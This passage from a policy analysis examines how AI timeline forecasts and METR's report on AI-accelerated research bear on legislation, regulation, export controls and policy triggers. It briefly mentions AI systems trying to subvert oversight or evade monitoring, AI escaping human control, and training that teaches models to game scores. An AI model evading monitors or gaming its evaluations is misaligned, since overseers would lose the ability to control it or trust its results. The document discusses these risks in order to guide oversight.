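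The hearing shows that senators thought the forecaster was worth listening to. The hearing can't have led to the White House accord on AI, because President Trump and the companies had signed it the day before.

### After METR's November report

On November 5, 2026, METR published its finding that AI was probably speeding up Anthropic's research. This finding had a better chance of changing policy than *AI 2027* did, because it concerned the present and came from an organisation that had seen the company's data. The news reached military readers by November 19, when the defence site Defense One published Croxton (2026), *‘I was seriously wrong’*, with a headline saying that superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year.

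**United States.** The December deadline for AI companies to set up safety teams and hire auditors implemented the September accord. METR's report therefore did not start the process, though it may have added urgency.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September to ban superintelligent AI. Reason reported in November that Casar now called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. In early December, Sanders called AI a "national emergency" and repeated his earlier demand for a pause, according to Newsweek. Casar's new emphasis fits METR's subject more closely, but it may have other explanations. Sponsors often narrow a bill to win votes, Kokotajlo had warned the Senate about the same danger in September, and the November 3 congressional elections gave every member a reason to announce new priorities.

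Europe's clearest steps came months before the report. On July 31, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) described a 38-person Commission unit, and two days later the Commission gained the power to enforce its rules for advanced models. If the Commission acts against an AI company this winter, it will be using powers and staff it had before the report.

On November 3, two days before METR published its report, China's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation, as well as safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system. The same month, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Some forecasters feared an intelligence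 explosion after reading METR's report, but the essay may not have been a response to it, because Chinese writers have known the idea for years and an essay in a party journal probably takes some time to prepare.

These officials already had many other reasons to act:

| Month in 2026 | Incidents, resignations and public pressure | What officials did |
|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack; Anthropic reported three incidents of its own | Brussels set up its new team |
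| August | More than 1,000 staff of AI companies had signed a letter about losing control of AI | A House subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing; state attorneys general told it to preserve records |
| September | Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning about extinction; polls showed public concern | Sanders and Casar introduced their bill; the White House signed its accord; Kokotajlo testified |
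| October | OpenAI fired three safety researchers, who disputed its reasons | The White House accord was a month old |
| November | METR published its report; the AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier | China promised faster legislation; Casar proposed a narrower ban |

By September 11, eight weeks before METR's report, the Los Angeles Times had described policymakers "from Washington to Sacramento" racing to impose new guardrails. A poll that month, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. The incidents explain many of these steps better than the forecasts do. The August requests to OpenAI specifically concerned the Hugging Face attack, which was reason enough to want an investigation without a forecast of when superhuman AI would arrive.

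When officials are already this active, a new policy after a report is only weak evidence that the report influenced them. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that METR's report would prompt officials to do something notable within a month. If it wouldn't, there is still a 90% chance that they do so for other reasons. Seeing them act then raises the estimate only from 50% to 53% (0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9)).

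A policy's details are better evidence of what prompted it than its timing. If Congress demanded METR's unredacted report, or a regulator limited how much AI may speed up a company's research, the Hugging Face attack would not explain it. But calling for auditors or safety teams is a natural response to almost any worry about AI. Outsiders could also look for METR's figures in committee papers and official speeches, and compare drafts from before and after November 5.

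A forecast can matter more after an incident, so there may be no single answer to how much credit each deserves. In an invented example, the chance of a new law is 5% with neither, 10% with only a forecast, 30% with only an incident and 60% with both. The forecast then adds five percentage points without an incident and 30 after one. Kokotajlo combined the two in his testimony, using the attack as evidence of what AI agents already do and the forecast as a reason to expect worse soon.

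### What local officials thought before and after ChatGPT

Surveys can measure how officials' opinions change without relying on the few who happen to give interviews. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports two surveys that asked elected county, municipal and township officials the same questions, first in the spring of 2022 and again in May and June 2023. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys.

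| Question | 2022 (524 officials) | 2023 (504 officials) |
|---|---|---|
| The government should regulate AI | 56% | 74% |
| The same question, Republicans only | 43% | 68% |
| The same question, Democrats only | 75% | 84% |
| AI's overall effect by 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |
| AI's overall effect by 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |

Support for regulation rose by 18 percentage points. With random samples of this size, the 95% interval for the change would be about 12 to 24 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Hatz and colleagues think ChatGPT was probably important but can't rule out other influences that year. They expect similar jumps in support when AI next advances suddenly.

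These officials could have changed their minds by using the product or watching their constituents use it, without reading a forecast. This is a reason to expect visible AI systems to change opinion more than forecast dates do, though the survey didn't compare the two.

The results also show that Republicans and Democrats had similar expectations about most of AI's risks and benefits but disagreed about policy. Democrats were more supportive of measures including retraining, stronger antitrust rules and safety regulation. Even if a forecast convinced both parties of the same date, much of that disagreement might remain.

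Local officials may also be poorly prepared to use a forecast. Only 30% felt informed enough to make decisions about AI, while 52% did not, and 57% thought their local government was unlikely to have to make such decisions in the next few years.

### What national security officials expected in 2026

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues surveyed people with more direct influence. They invited 350 national security specialists, and 111 responded between April 30 and July 15, 2026. Of those, 87% worked or had worked for the US government, and 93% had dealt with AI policy, risk or strategy. The Institute for Security and Technology ran the survey and found respondents through its professional contacts and their suggestions, so the results describe officials who follow AI rather than officials in general. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, funded the survey.

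Each survey respondent was asked for an early, a middle and a late estimate of when AI would have human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains. The median middle estimate was 2032, and 80% of respondents expected such a system by 2035. Their median estimate for AI far beyond human ability was 2038, although 20 respondents thought it would never exist.

These officials expected AGI 18 years earlier than the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, whose median that spring was 2050. The officials' definition of AGI was different but at least as demanding, so the difference in definitions can't easily explain the gap. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues note that the officials' dates are close to those of the AI Futures Project and Metaculus, and take this as a sign that different groups can all see the same leap in capability. The officials may also have read those forecasts. They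 weren't asked where their dates came from, though their answers would have been useful evidence of whether the forecasts influenced them.

Most respondents were worried as well as expecting AGI soon:

- Their median probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33%. The middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%.
- About a quarter (26%) put the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people by 2050 at 10% or more.
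- Of the 56 people who gave both an estimate of this risk and the highest level society should accept, 61% put the risk at or above their own limit.

The survey's press release, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, misreported one of these results. Half of the respondents gave a probability of at least 33% that AI would escape human control within ten years, but the release said that 33% of respondents expected this to happen. A legislator who read only the release would think that two-thirds of these specialists had dismissed the danger, when 87% of them put the chance at 10% or higher.

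The respondents expected a near date but disagreed about what to do. Cybersecurity Dive reports that roughly a quarter wanted federal rules across all sectors, 31% wanted separate rules for each sector and 36% wanted a mixture. When asked about the biggest gaps in defending against AI threats, 59% chose the speed of the response and 48% chose legal and regulatory frameworks. Several wrote that there was no process for turning a warning into a decision. One thought that colleagues wrongly believed they had time "to act, react, and plan".

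A minority of respondents rejected timelines as a guide to policy. One didn't consider AGI a useful concept for policy, and another argued that the government could improve its capabilities without judging how likely AGI was. They have a point about measures like better cybersecurity, but not about expensive ones like Kokotajlo's computing limit.

If these answers are typical of officials who follow AI, another early forecast will add little to what they already believe. It could still matter to their colleagues, who many respondents thought were underestimating the pace of change. The survey closed six days before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack and almost four months before METR's report, so surveying the same people again could show how much their views have changed since, though not which event changed them.

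### Testing the effect of a date

Neither survey can show whether expecting AGI sooner makes officials support stronger policy. Officials who expect AGI soon may favour regulation for that reason, or they may have read about both ideas in the same sources. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues call their analysis primarily descriptive and did not try to identify causes. An experiment could test for this effect by giving officials randomly assigned dates, such as 2028 or 2045, and asking which policies they support.

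Such an experiment would need a fairly large sample. If about half of the officials initially support a policy, the smallest difference between two equal groups that a standard test would detect 80% of the time is about 2.8 × √(0.5/*n*), where *n* is the number of people in each group. With 111 officials in total, that is 27 percentage points. With the 504 in the 2023 survey of local officials, it is about 12. A test with the larger sample could reliably detect an effect as big as the 18-point rise after ChatGPT, but one with the smaller sample could easily miss it.

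Researchers could also ask officials about both of Kokotajlo's requests, transparency and limits on research computing. If the date influences officials in a sensible way, moving the forecast from 2045 to 2028 should raise support for the limits more than support for transparency. If support for both rises equally, the early date has probably just made officials more worried about AI. If neither changes, forecasters who want to influence policy might do better to explain what a government could do in the time that remains.

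## What a government can do with public and non-public forecasts

How much evidence a government must disclose when it acts on a timeline forecast depends on the procedure it uses. A legislature can pass a law without publishing its evidence, but an American agency that writes a regulation usually has to publish the technical data behind it. A classified estimate or a company's confidential forecast is therefore much more useful for planning than for regulating.

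| Use | Can a non-public forecast support it? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Legislation | Yes | Legislators can't show the evidence to voters |
| Regulation | Rarely as the main evidence | Agencies have to disclose data or give reasons |
| Budgets | Yes, for classified programmes | Other spending needs a public case |
| Contingency plans | Yes | The people who would carry out the plan have to know about it |
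| Inspection | Yes, for choosing what to inspect | Inspectors need legal powers or the company's consent |
| Export controls | Yes | Allies have to cooperate |
| Talks with allies | Yes, if they can see the evidence | Sharing it may expose a source |
| Talks with rivals | Rarely | Rivals will suspect a trick |

### Legislation

In 2024 Congress passed a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a ban. A House committee voted for it 50 to 0 on the same day its members heard classified evidence, which probably helped to win votes. When TikTok sued, the government gave the courts classified material too, but the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025 on the public record alone. Congress could pass an AI law in the same way, but only if the public evidence was strong enough by itself to defend the law in court.

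Winning the votes for an AI law would be harder than defending the law. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin says Democrats will have at least 250 seats in the new House and 56 in the Senate. An AI bill needs 60 senators to overcome a filibuster, so at least four must be Republicans. Overriding a veto by President Trump would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. Even if every Democrat voted in favour, supporters would need 11 Republican senators and about 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin thinks a bill could probably get 60 Senate votes, but that a strong one would struggle to survive a veto.

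Republicans who vote against their own president will want reasons they can give in public, and they can't quote a date from a classified forecast. But they may not need a date to support the measures that Wiblin expects to be most popular. One such measure would require companies to stop China from stealing their model weights before they train more powerful models, and it makes sense on any timeline.

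### The American rule on disclosing data

In the early 1970s, the Environmental Protection Agency limited emissions from new cement plants, based partly on tests whose details it had not published in time for comment. Cement makers sued. In *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the federal appeals court in Washington sent the limits back to the agency. The judges objected to rules based on data that was, to a critical degree, "known only to the agency".

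Later cases made this a general rule. According to *Portland Cement Doctrine*, a summary by ACUS, the federal body that studies agency procedure, agencies generally have to disclose the technical studies they rely on, including the underlying data, models and assumptions. These make up almost all of a timeline forecast apart from the predicted date. Anyone who challenges a regulation because material was withheld must also show that the secrecy harmed them, usually by raising an objection that could have changed the agency's decision. Outside forecasters could often raise such an objection, because changing one assumption can move the predicted date by decades.

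The same court applied the rule to redactions in the D.C. Circuit's *American Radio Relay League v. Federal Communications Commission* (2008). The commission had allowed companies to send broadband over power lines, and amateur radio operators feared interference. It had relied partly on five studies by its own engineers, which it released only after issuing the regulation, with passages blacked out. On one page it had hidden the text but left the heading, "New Information Arguing for Caution on HF BPL". (BPL is broadband over power lines.)

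The judges read the hidden passages in private and ordered the commission to release them for comment. They held that an agency can't rely on a study and publish only the parts it likes. An agency that based a regulation on METR's assessment of Anthropic could face the same objection because of Anthropic's redactions. But the commission had claimed only that the passages were internal deliberations, so the court did not have to decide whether an agency must release passages that contain trade secrets or classified intelligence.

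The rule also has a weak legal basis. Brett Kavanaugh, then one of the three judges, accepted it as binding but called its foundation "shaky". The Administrative Procedure Act requires an agency to give notice of a proposed regulation, take comments and explain its decision, but its section on making regulations doesn't mention disclosing data. In *Vermont Yankee* (1978), the Supreme Court told judges not to invent extra procedures. Kavanaugh now sits on the Supreme Court, which could overturn the rule. *Taking the Path Less Travelled*, a law review note, proposes that people could then request the same data under the Freedom of Information Act. Such requests would do little to reveal secret AI forecasts, because that act exempts classified information and confidential business information.

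The rule still stands for now. In the Fifth Circuit's *Airlines for America v. United States Department of Transportation* (2026), all 17 judges struck down a regulation on airline fees because the department had not let the public comment on a critical study. They cancelled all of it because the study supported its cost-benefit analysis. The decision does little to settle whether Kavanaugh is right, because the department admitted its mistake and agreed to start again.

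Suppose the Commerce Department wants to limit how much computing power companies use to automate AI research. A classified estimate gives a 50% chance of full automation by 2028, but the public evidence supports only 20%. The department could declassify the estimate, or show that the limit is worth its cost even at 20%. It might also try to use the Administrative Procedure Act's exemption for military and foreign affairs, though companies would probably argue that the exemption doesn't cover a limit on American research.

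### The European duty to give reasons

Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires legal acts to state the reasons on which they are based. For a measure that applies to everyone, describing the situation and the measure's aims can be enough. The Commission could therefore write, without publishing a full forecasting model, that AI research may soon be largely automated.

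A government still needs evidence it can show to a court. In 2006 the European Court of Justice annulled a reform of cotton subsidies because the EU had estimated the future profitability of cotton without counting some labour costs. The judges required the EU to set out the basic facts behind the reform and show that it had considered all the relevant ones, but they did not make their own forecast. An AI regulation might fail in the same way if its supporting forecast ignored an obvious limit, such as the supply of chips.

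EU courts also allow some secrecy when a decision affects a particular person. In a 2013 case about a man on a terrorism sanctions list, the Court of Justice accepted that authorities might have to withhold evidence from him for security reasons. Judges could still examine the evidence, and the man might receive only a summary. If the authorities refused to show evidence to the court, the judges would decide without it, so a government can't expect a court to consider a forecast that it won't show the judges.

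### Using a secret forecast to decide what to prepare

As Judge David Tatel pointed out in the power line case, an agency doesn't have to disclose a study it doesn't rely on. Officials can therefore legitimately read a secret forecast, decide that automated AI research needs attention, and then collect evidence that they can publish.

A classified report might warn that AI is taking over research faster than public data suggests. Officials could ask companies what share of their computing power goes to AI-designed experiments, and commission an independent study of the answers. They could then base a proposed regulation on the study. If the study finds nothing unusual, they should drop the proposal or declassify the report. They can't act on the secret forecast and give the public an invented reason. In 2019 the Supreme Court blocked a citizenship question on the US census because the government's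 stated reason didn't match the evidence of why it had acted.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests that governments set up confidential reporting by companies, perhaps publishing only industry totals. The figures it describes as most promising include how companies divide their computing power, how often they use AI for high-stakes decisions, and how often AI systems try to subvert oversight. Totals and averages protect companies' secrets only if enough companies report. If a government publishes the average of two companies' figures, each company can work out the other's exactly. With five companies, each can work out only the average of the other four.

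A secret forecast can help justify spending that is also secret. Congress already funds intelligence programmes through classified documents, so an agency could use a classified AI forecast to ask for more analysts. Public spending, however, needs arguments that can be made in public. In August 2026, the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, proposed 23 measures to prepare for automated AI research. It wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's centre for testing AI, at least $84 million a year, a budget IFP had earlier recommended along with a staff of 184. CAISI would be useful even if AI research were never fully automated, so its supporters can argue for the money without a secret forecast of when automation will happen.

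Contingency plans are the easiest use for a secret forecast, because a plan takes away nobody's rights until someone carries it out. IFP recommends a classified presidential memorandum directing intelligence agencies to look for signs of imminent danger from Chinese AI. Analysts from several agencies would work together and share raw intelligence. But IFP wants CAISI to take public advice when it writes guidelines for a sudden jump in AI capabilities. AI companies would need to see such a plan to practise it, since it would require them to move staff and computers to other work.

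Inspectors can use secret forecasts to decide where to look. The EU's AI Office, for example, could start by questioning a company whose confidential estimate is that it will reach a dangerous capability within months. The office would have to state the purpose of a formal request for information, but this would not reveal a secret, because the company already knows its own forecast. An intelligence report is harder to use, because a specific question could reveal what the government has learned. Inspectors can ask several companies the same question to hide which one prompted it.

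### Export controls and international talks

American officials can base export controls on secret forecasts more easily than they can other regulations. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act's rules on public comment and court review. The Commerce Department could therefore restrict a type of chip because of a classified estimate without having to publish the estimate.

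Chip controls that work for a few years may fail later, so their value depends heavily on when transformative AI arrives. If it arrived in 2028, China would have had about six years to respond to the broad chip controls of 2022. If it arrived in 2035, China would have had 13, and the controls would have given it a strong reason to build its own chip industry. To address this, IFP proposes restricting the machines that make chips as well. It estimates that the United States has about ten times as much AI computing power as China and a lead of about eight months in AI capabilities. It thinks tighter controls and better protection against copying might extend that lead to more than two years in the best case.

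Export controls on chipmaking equipment depend on allies whose companies make many of the machines. The United States can share a classified forecast with a few allied officials, but their governments also have to explain the lost sales to companies and voters. An American forecast that nobody else can check will look self-serving if the United States uses it to ask allies to stop competing with American suppliers. Officials could reduce this suspicion by publishing the forecast's assumptions and keeping only the intelligence secret.

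A secret forecast is nearly useless for persuading a rival such as China. If American officials say that AI will soon become dangerous but won't show their evidence, Chinese officials may think they are trying to slow a competitor down. Public measurements that both sides can repeat are more persuasive. The two governments also don't have to agree on when AI will become dangerous. IFP points out that people who disagree about how far automation will go might still agree on what to do if it crosses a specific threshold. A negotiator who thinks automation will never cross that threshold gives up little by signing such an agreement.

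Both sides would need a way to check compliance. Devices in data centres could measure power use, which would indicate what kind of work the computers are doing, and inspectors could rerun a small sample of the work to see whether it matches what the operator reported. Neither method is mature, and by some optimistic counts barely 50 people work on them. IFP compares the task with Project Vela, an American programme to detect Soviet nuclear tests. Vela began in 1959, four years before the two countries signed the treaty it helped to verify. If AI verification takes as long, governments that might want an agreement in 2030 need to start the research now.

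### When a forecast changes a decision

A government can decide whether to prepare without knowing a precise date. Suppose that preparing a measure costs *C* and prevents a loss *H* if AI reaches a dangerous milestone before the measure could otherwise take effect. If the probability of such an early arrival is *p*, preparing prevents an average loss of *pH*. It is worthwhile when *pH* is greater than *C*, that is, when *p* is greater than *C*/*H*.

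In this invented example, *H* is $20 billion. A government is considering drafting emergency rules, which would cost $1 billion, and building secure data centres, which would cost $6 billion. Public forecasts suggest a 10% chance of an early arrival, but a secret report raises the government's estimate to 50%.

| Measure | Cost | Worthwhile above | Average loss prevented at 10% | Average loss prevented at 50% |
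|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency rules | 1 | 5% | 2 | 10 |
| Secure data centres | 6 | 30% | 2 | 10 |

The government should draft the rules whether the probability is 10% or 50%. The secret report changes only the decision about the data centres, which would produce a net loss of 4 at 10% and a net gain of 4 at 50%. If the government would have drafted the rules without the secret report, it can defend them using only the public forecasts. To build the data centres, it has to either declassify part of the report to justify them or pay for them from a secret budget.

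The example assumes that preparation prevents the whole loss and that each measure prevents a separate loss of 20. It also assumes that the government has to decide now, cares only about average results, and believes the secret report. Finally, it assumes that preparing doesn't affect when AI arrives, and that the money is wasted if AI arrives later or never.

The last assumption is often wrong, because many preparations have other uses. If a measure brings a benefit *B* no matter when AI arrives, it is worthwhile when *p* is greater than (*C* − *B*)/*H*. Suppose the secure data centres would be worth 5 for protecting other government work. The threshold then drops from 30% to (6 − 5)/20, or 5%. The government should now build them even if it relies on the public forecasts, so the secret report no longer changes either decision.

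IFP chose its 23 measures on similar grounds. They should be cheap, or useful even if AI research is never automated. They should target serious and irreversible harms without slowing the spread of existing AI or putting careful companies at a disadvantage. They also shouldn't create a regulator that someone is likely to misuse, since a new power can do harm long after the forecast that justified it proves wrong.

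IFP's measures include a small trial version of the secure data centre. IFP cites estimates by the research organisation RAND of $37–50 million for a trial facility and $277–345 million for a full-scale one. A government that is unsure about AI timelines can build the trial facility first and learn how long the full-scale one would take to build.

### Lead times and triggers

The relevant probability in the example is that of the AI milestone arriving before a policy could take effect. It depends on how quickly the government acts as well as on AI progress. A regulation that takes two years to write, discuss and enforce is too late if officials start one year before the milestone. Kavanaugh complained in the power line case that courts had turned a quick process into a laborious one. An agency can shorten the delay by drafting a regulation and taking comments on it before it is needed.

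Officials can then wait for a trigger, an observable event agreed in advance that brings the prepared policy into force. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes similar commitments, under which a company whose AI model has a certain capability must have certain protections in place, and must delay the model if those protections are missing. IFP wants to apply the idea to automated research. If automated research crossed a danger threshold, the government would encourage companies to move staff and computing power to safety research or to spreading existing AI.

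A trigger has to come early enough for the response to work. If a capability doubles every *d* months, becomes dangerous at level *D* and sets off the trigger at level *T*, the warning time is *d* × log₂(*D*/*T*) months. IFP estimates that AI's cyberattack and cyberdefence abilities double about every five months.

| Doubling time | Time the government needs | Where the trigger must be |
|---|---|---|
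| 5 months | 24 months | 4% of the dangerous level |
| 5 months | 6 months | 44% of the dangerous level |
| 2.5 months | 6 months | 19% of the dangerous level |

A government that needs two years to respond has to act when AI has only 4% of the dangerous level of capability, and many people will think it is overreacting. If it prepares well enough to respond in six months, it can wait until AI reaches 44%. But if progress then doubles in speed, as METR thinks it roughly has at Anthropic, a 44% trigger leaves only three months to respond, so the government should set the trigger lower.

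Tests for a trigger also take time and money. Karnofsky suggests first designing the hardest useful test, such as whether an AI can guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a chemical weapon. Testers could then look for cheaper tests that any model able to pass the hard one would also pass. They wouldn't need to run the hard test while models fail the cheaper ones.

### Public data or company data

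A trigger based on public data is easier to defend, because companies, courts and foreign governments can check whether its conditions have been met. But it can take effect late. If a company uses a model internally for four months before releasing it, the model can't set off a trigger that depends on public tests during that time.

Whether public measurements show acceleration also depends on the comparison used. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to past results on four measures of AI capability, then checked which curves best predicted results left out of the fitting. In April, three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven by models that reason step by step. But in August, IFP wrote that Epoch AI's tests showed no recent speed-up and that Anthropic's own tests suggested a new and faster trend. If a rule applied "when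 AI progress accelerates", with no further detail, officials would have been left arguing about whether it had taken effect. They need to name the measure, the starting date and the size of the change.

Company data can give earlier warning. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. A government could set a trigger at, say, AI leading half of a company's research tasks. The company would then have a reason to change what counts as "leading" a task just before it reached 50%, so the government should settle the definition first and have someone other than the company apply it.

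A limit based on a bad measure can restrict the wrong model even when the data is accurate. OpenAI has proposed that AI companies agree on limits based on pretraining loss, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text. A company would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz thanks OpenAI for releasing the figures, which also help its competitors. But he notes that pretraining loss doesn't reflect later training, and that companies get different scores when they divide text differently or test on different data.

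Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea of shared measures but thinks loss has drawbacks as a limit. The Chinese news site IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his comparison of OpenAI's models, using Anthropic's capability index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
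| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3, because later training greatly improved o1 and o3 without changing their loss much. A limit on loss alone could also push companies to rely more on that later training, which can teach models to get high scores in unintended ways. Kaplan would rather combine several checks, including capability tests on finished models, tests of whether they can evade monitoring, and outside auditors working inside the companies. He also suggests a delay before a company uses a new model to build the next one.

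A government could start an inspection when company data meets a warning threshold, since an inspection does little harm if the warning is false. It could delay an expensive restriction until inspectors confirm the warning or public tests show the same change. Because this delays the restriction, the government should set the threshold low enough that an inspection can finish before the restriction is needed.

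The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in Congress in June 2026, would require a company to tell the government when one of its internal models has shown, without prompting, that it could materially speed up or automate AI research. The government would learn of the danger before the model's release, but the company would be the first to judge what counts as "materially".

### Forecasts from public bodies

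A government that wants citable evidence can use forecasts from an official body. The second *International AI Safety Report*, published in February 2026, is the work of more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. The experts had the final say over the text. They considered it plausible that by 2030 AI progress would slow, continue at its current pace or accelerate dramatically, for instance if AI began to speed up AI research.

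The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, took a similar approach that month in *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories Through 2030*. The report describes four scenarios, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, and the OECD considers all four plausible. In the fastest scenario, AI matches or exceeds people in most or all cognitive abilities by 2030.

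Both bodies handle disagreement by including every outcome that a substantial group of experts takes seriously. This makes it easier for countries with different views to accept the result, and stops one confident forecaster from deciding the date for everyone. But neither body gives each outcome a probability. In the data centre example, an official who privately gives the fast scenario a 10% chance should refuse the money and one who gives it 50% should approve it, yet both could cite the same OECD paper.

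A public body could keep the scenarios and also publish the range of probabilities its experts assign to them. Suppose most experts put the chance of an early arrival between 10% and 50%. All of these experts should support the emergency rules, which are worthwhile above 5%. Their disagreement matters only for measures with thresholds inside the range, such as the data centres, which are worthwhile above 30%. The body could then study the questions that divide the experts on those measures, instead of trying to agree on a date.

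### Building resilience without relying on dates

Some preparations are worth making under every scenario. IFP argues for more investment in resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from serious disruption caused by AI. Resilience could also allow AI research to go further before anyone needs to slow it down. IFP thinks the government would not have needed to restrict Anthropic's Claude Mythos model if important software had been secure and easy to update.

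Many of its proposals also protect against dangers other than AI. It recommends that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention spend $80 million a year looking for new diseases in wastewater and among travellers, and it recommends larger stocks of respirators. The risk of a natural pandemic would justify both. It also proposes using AI to rewrite hundreds of millions of lines of old code in a safer programming language, which would help protect against ordinary criminals as well as AI agents. Officials who distrust every timeline forecast can still support these measures without defending a date that may turn out to be wrong.

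However, a government can't do everything at once, and forecast dates help it decide what to do first. IFP itself estimated in August 2026 that Chinese organisations would be able to deploy models as capable as Claude Mythos widely by the end of the year, which left about four months to prepare. One of its proposals is a three-year national effort to find and fix flaws in open-source software. An agency that expected such models in 2029 could begin with the code that is easiest to fix, but an agency with four months left should start with the software that hospitals and power companies depend on.
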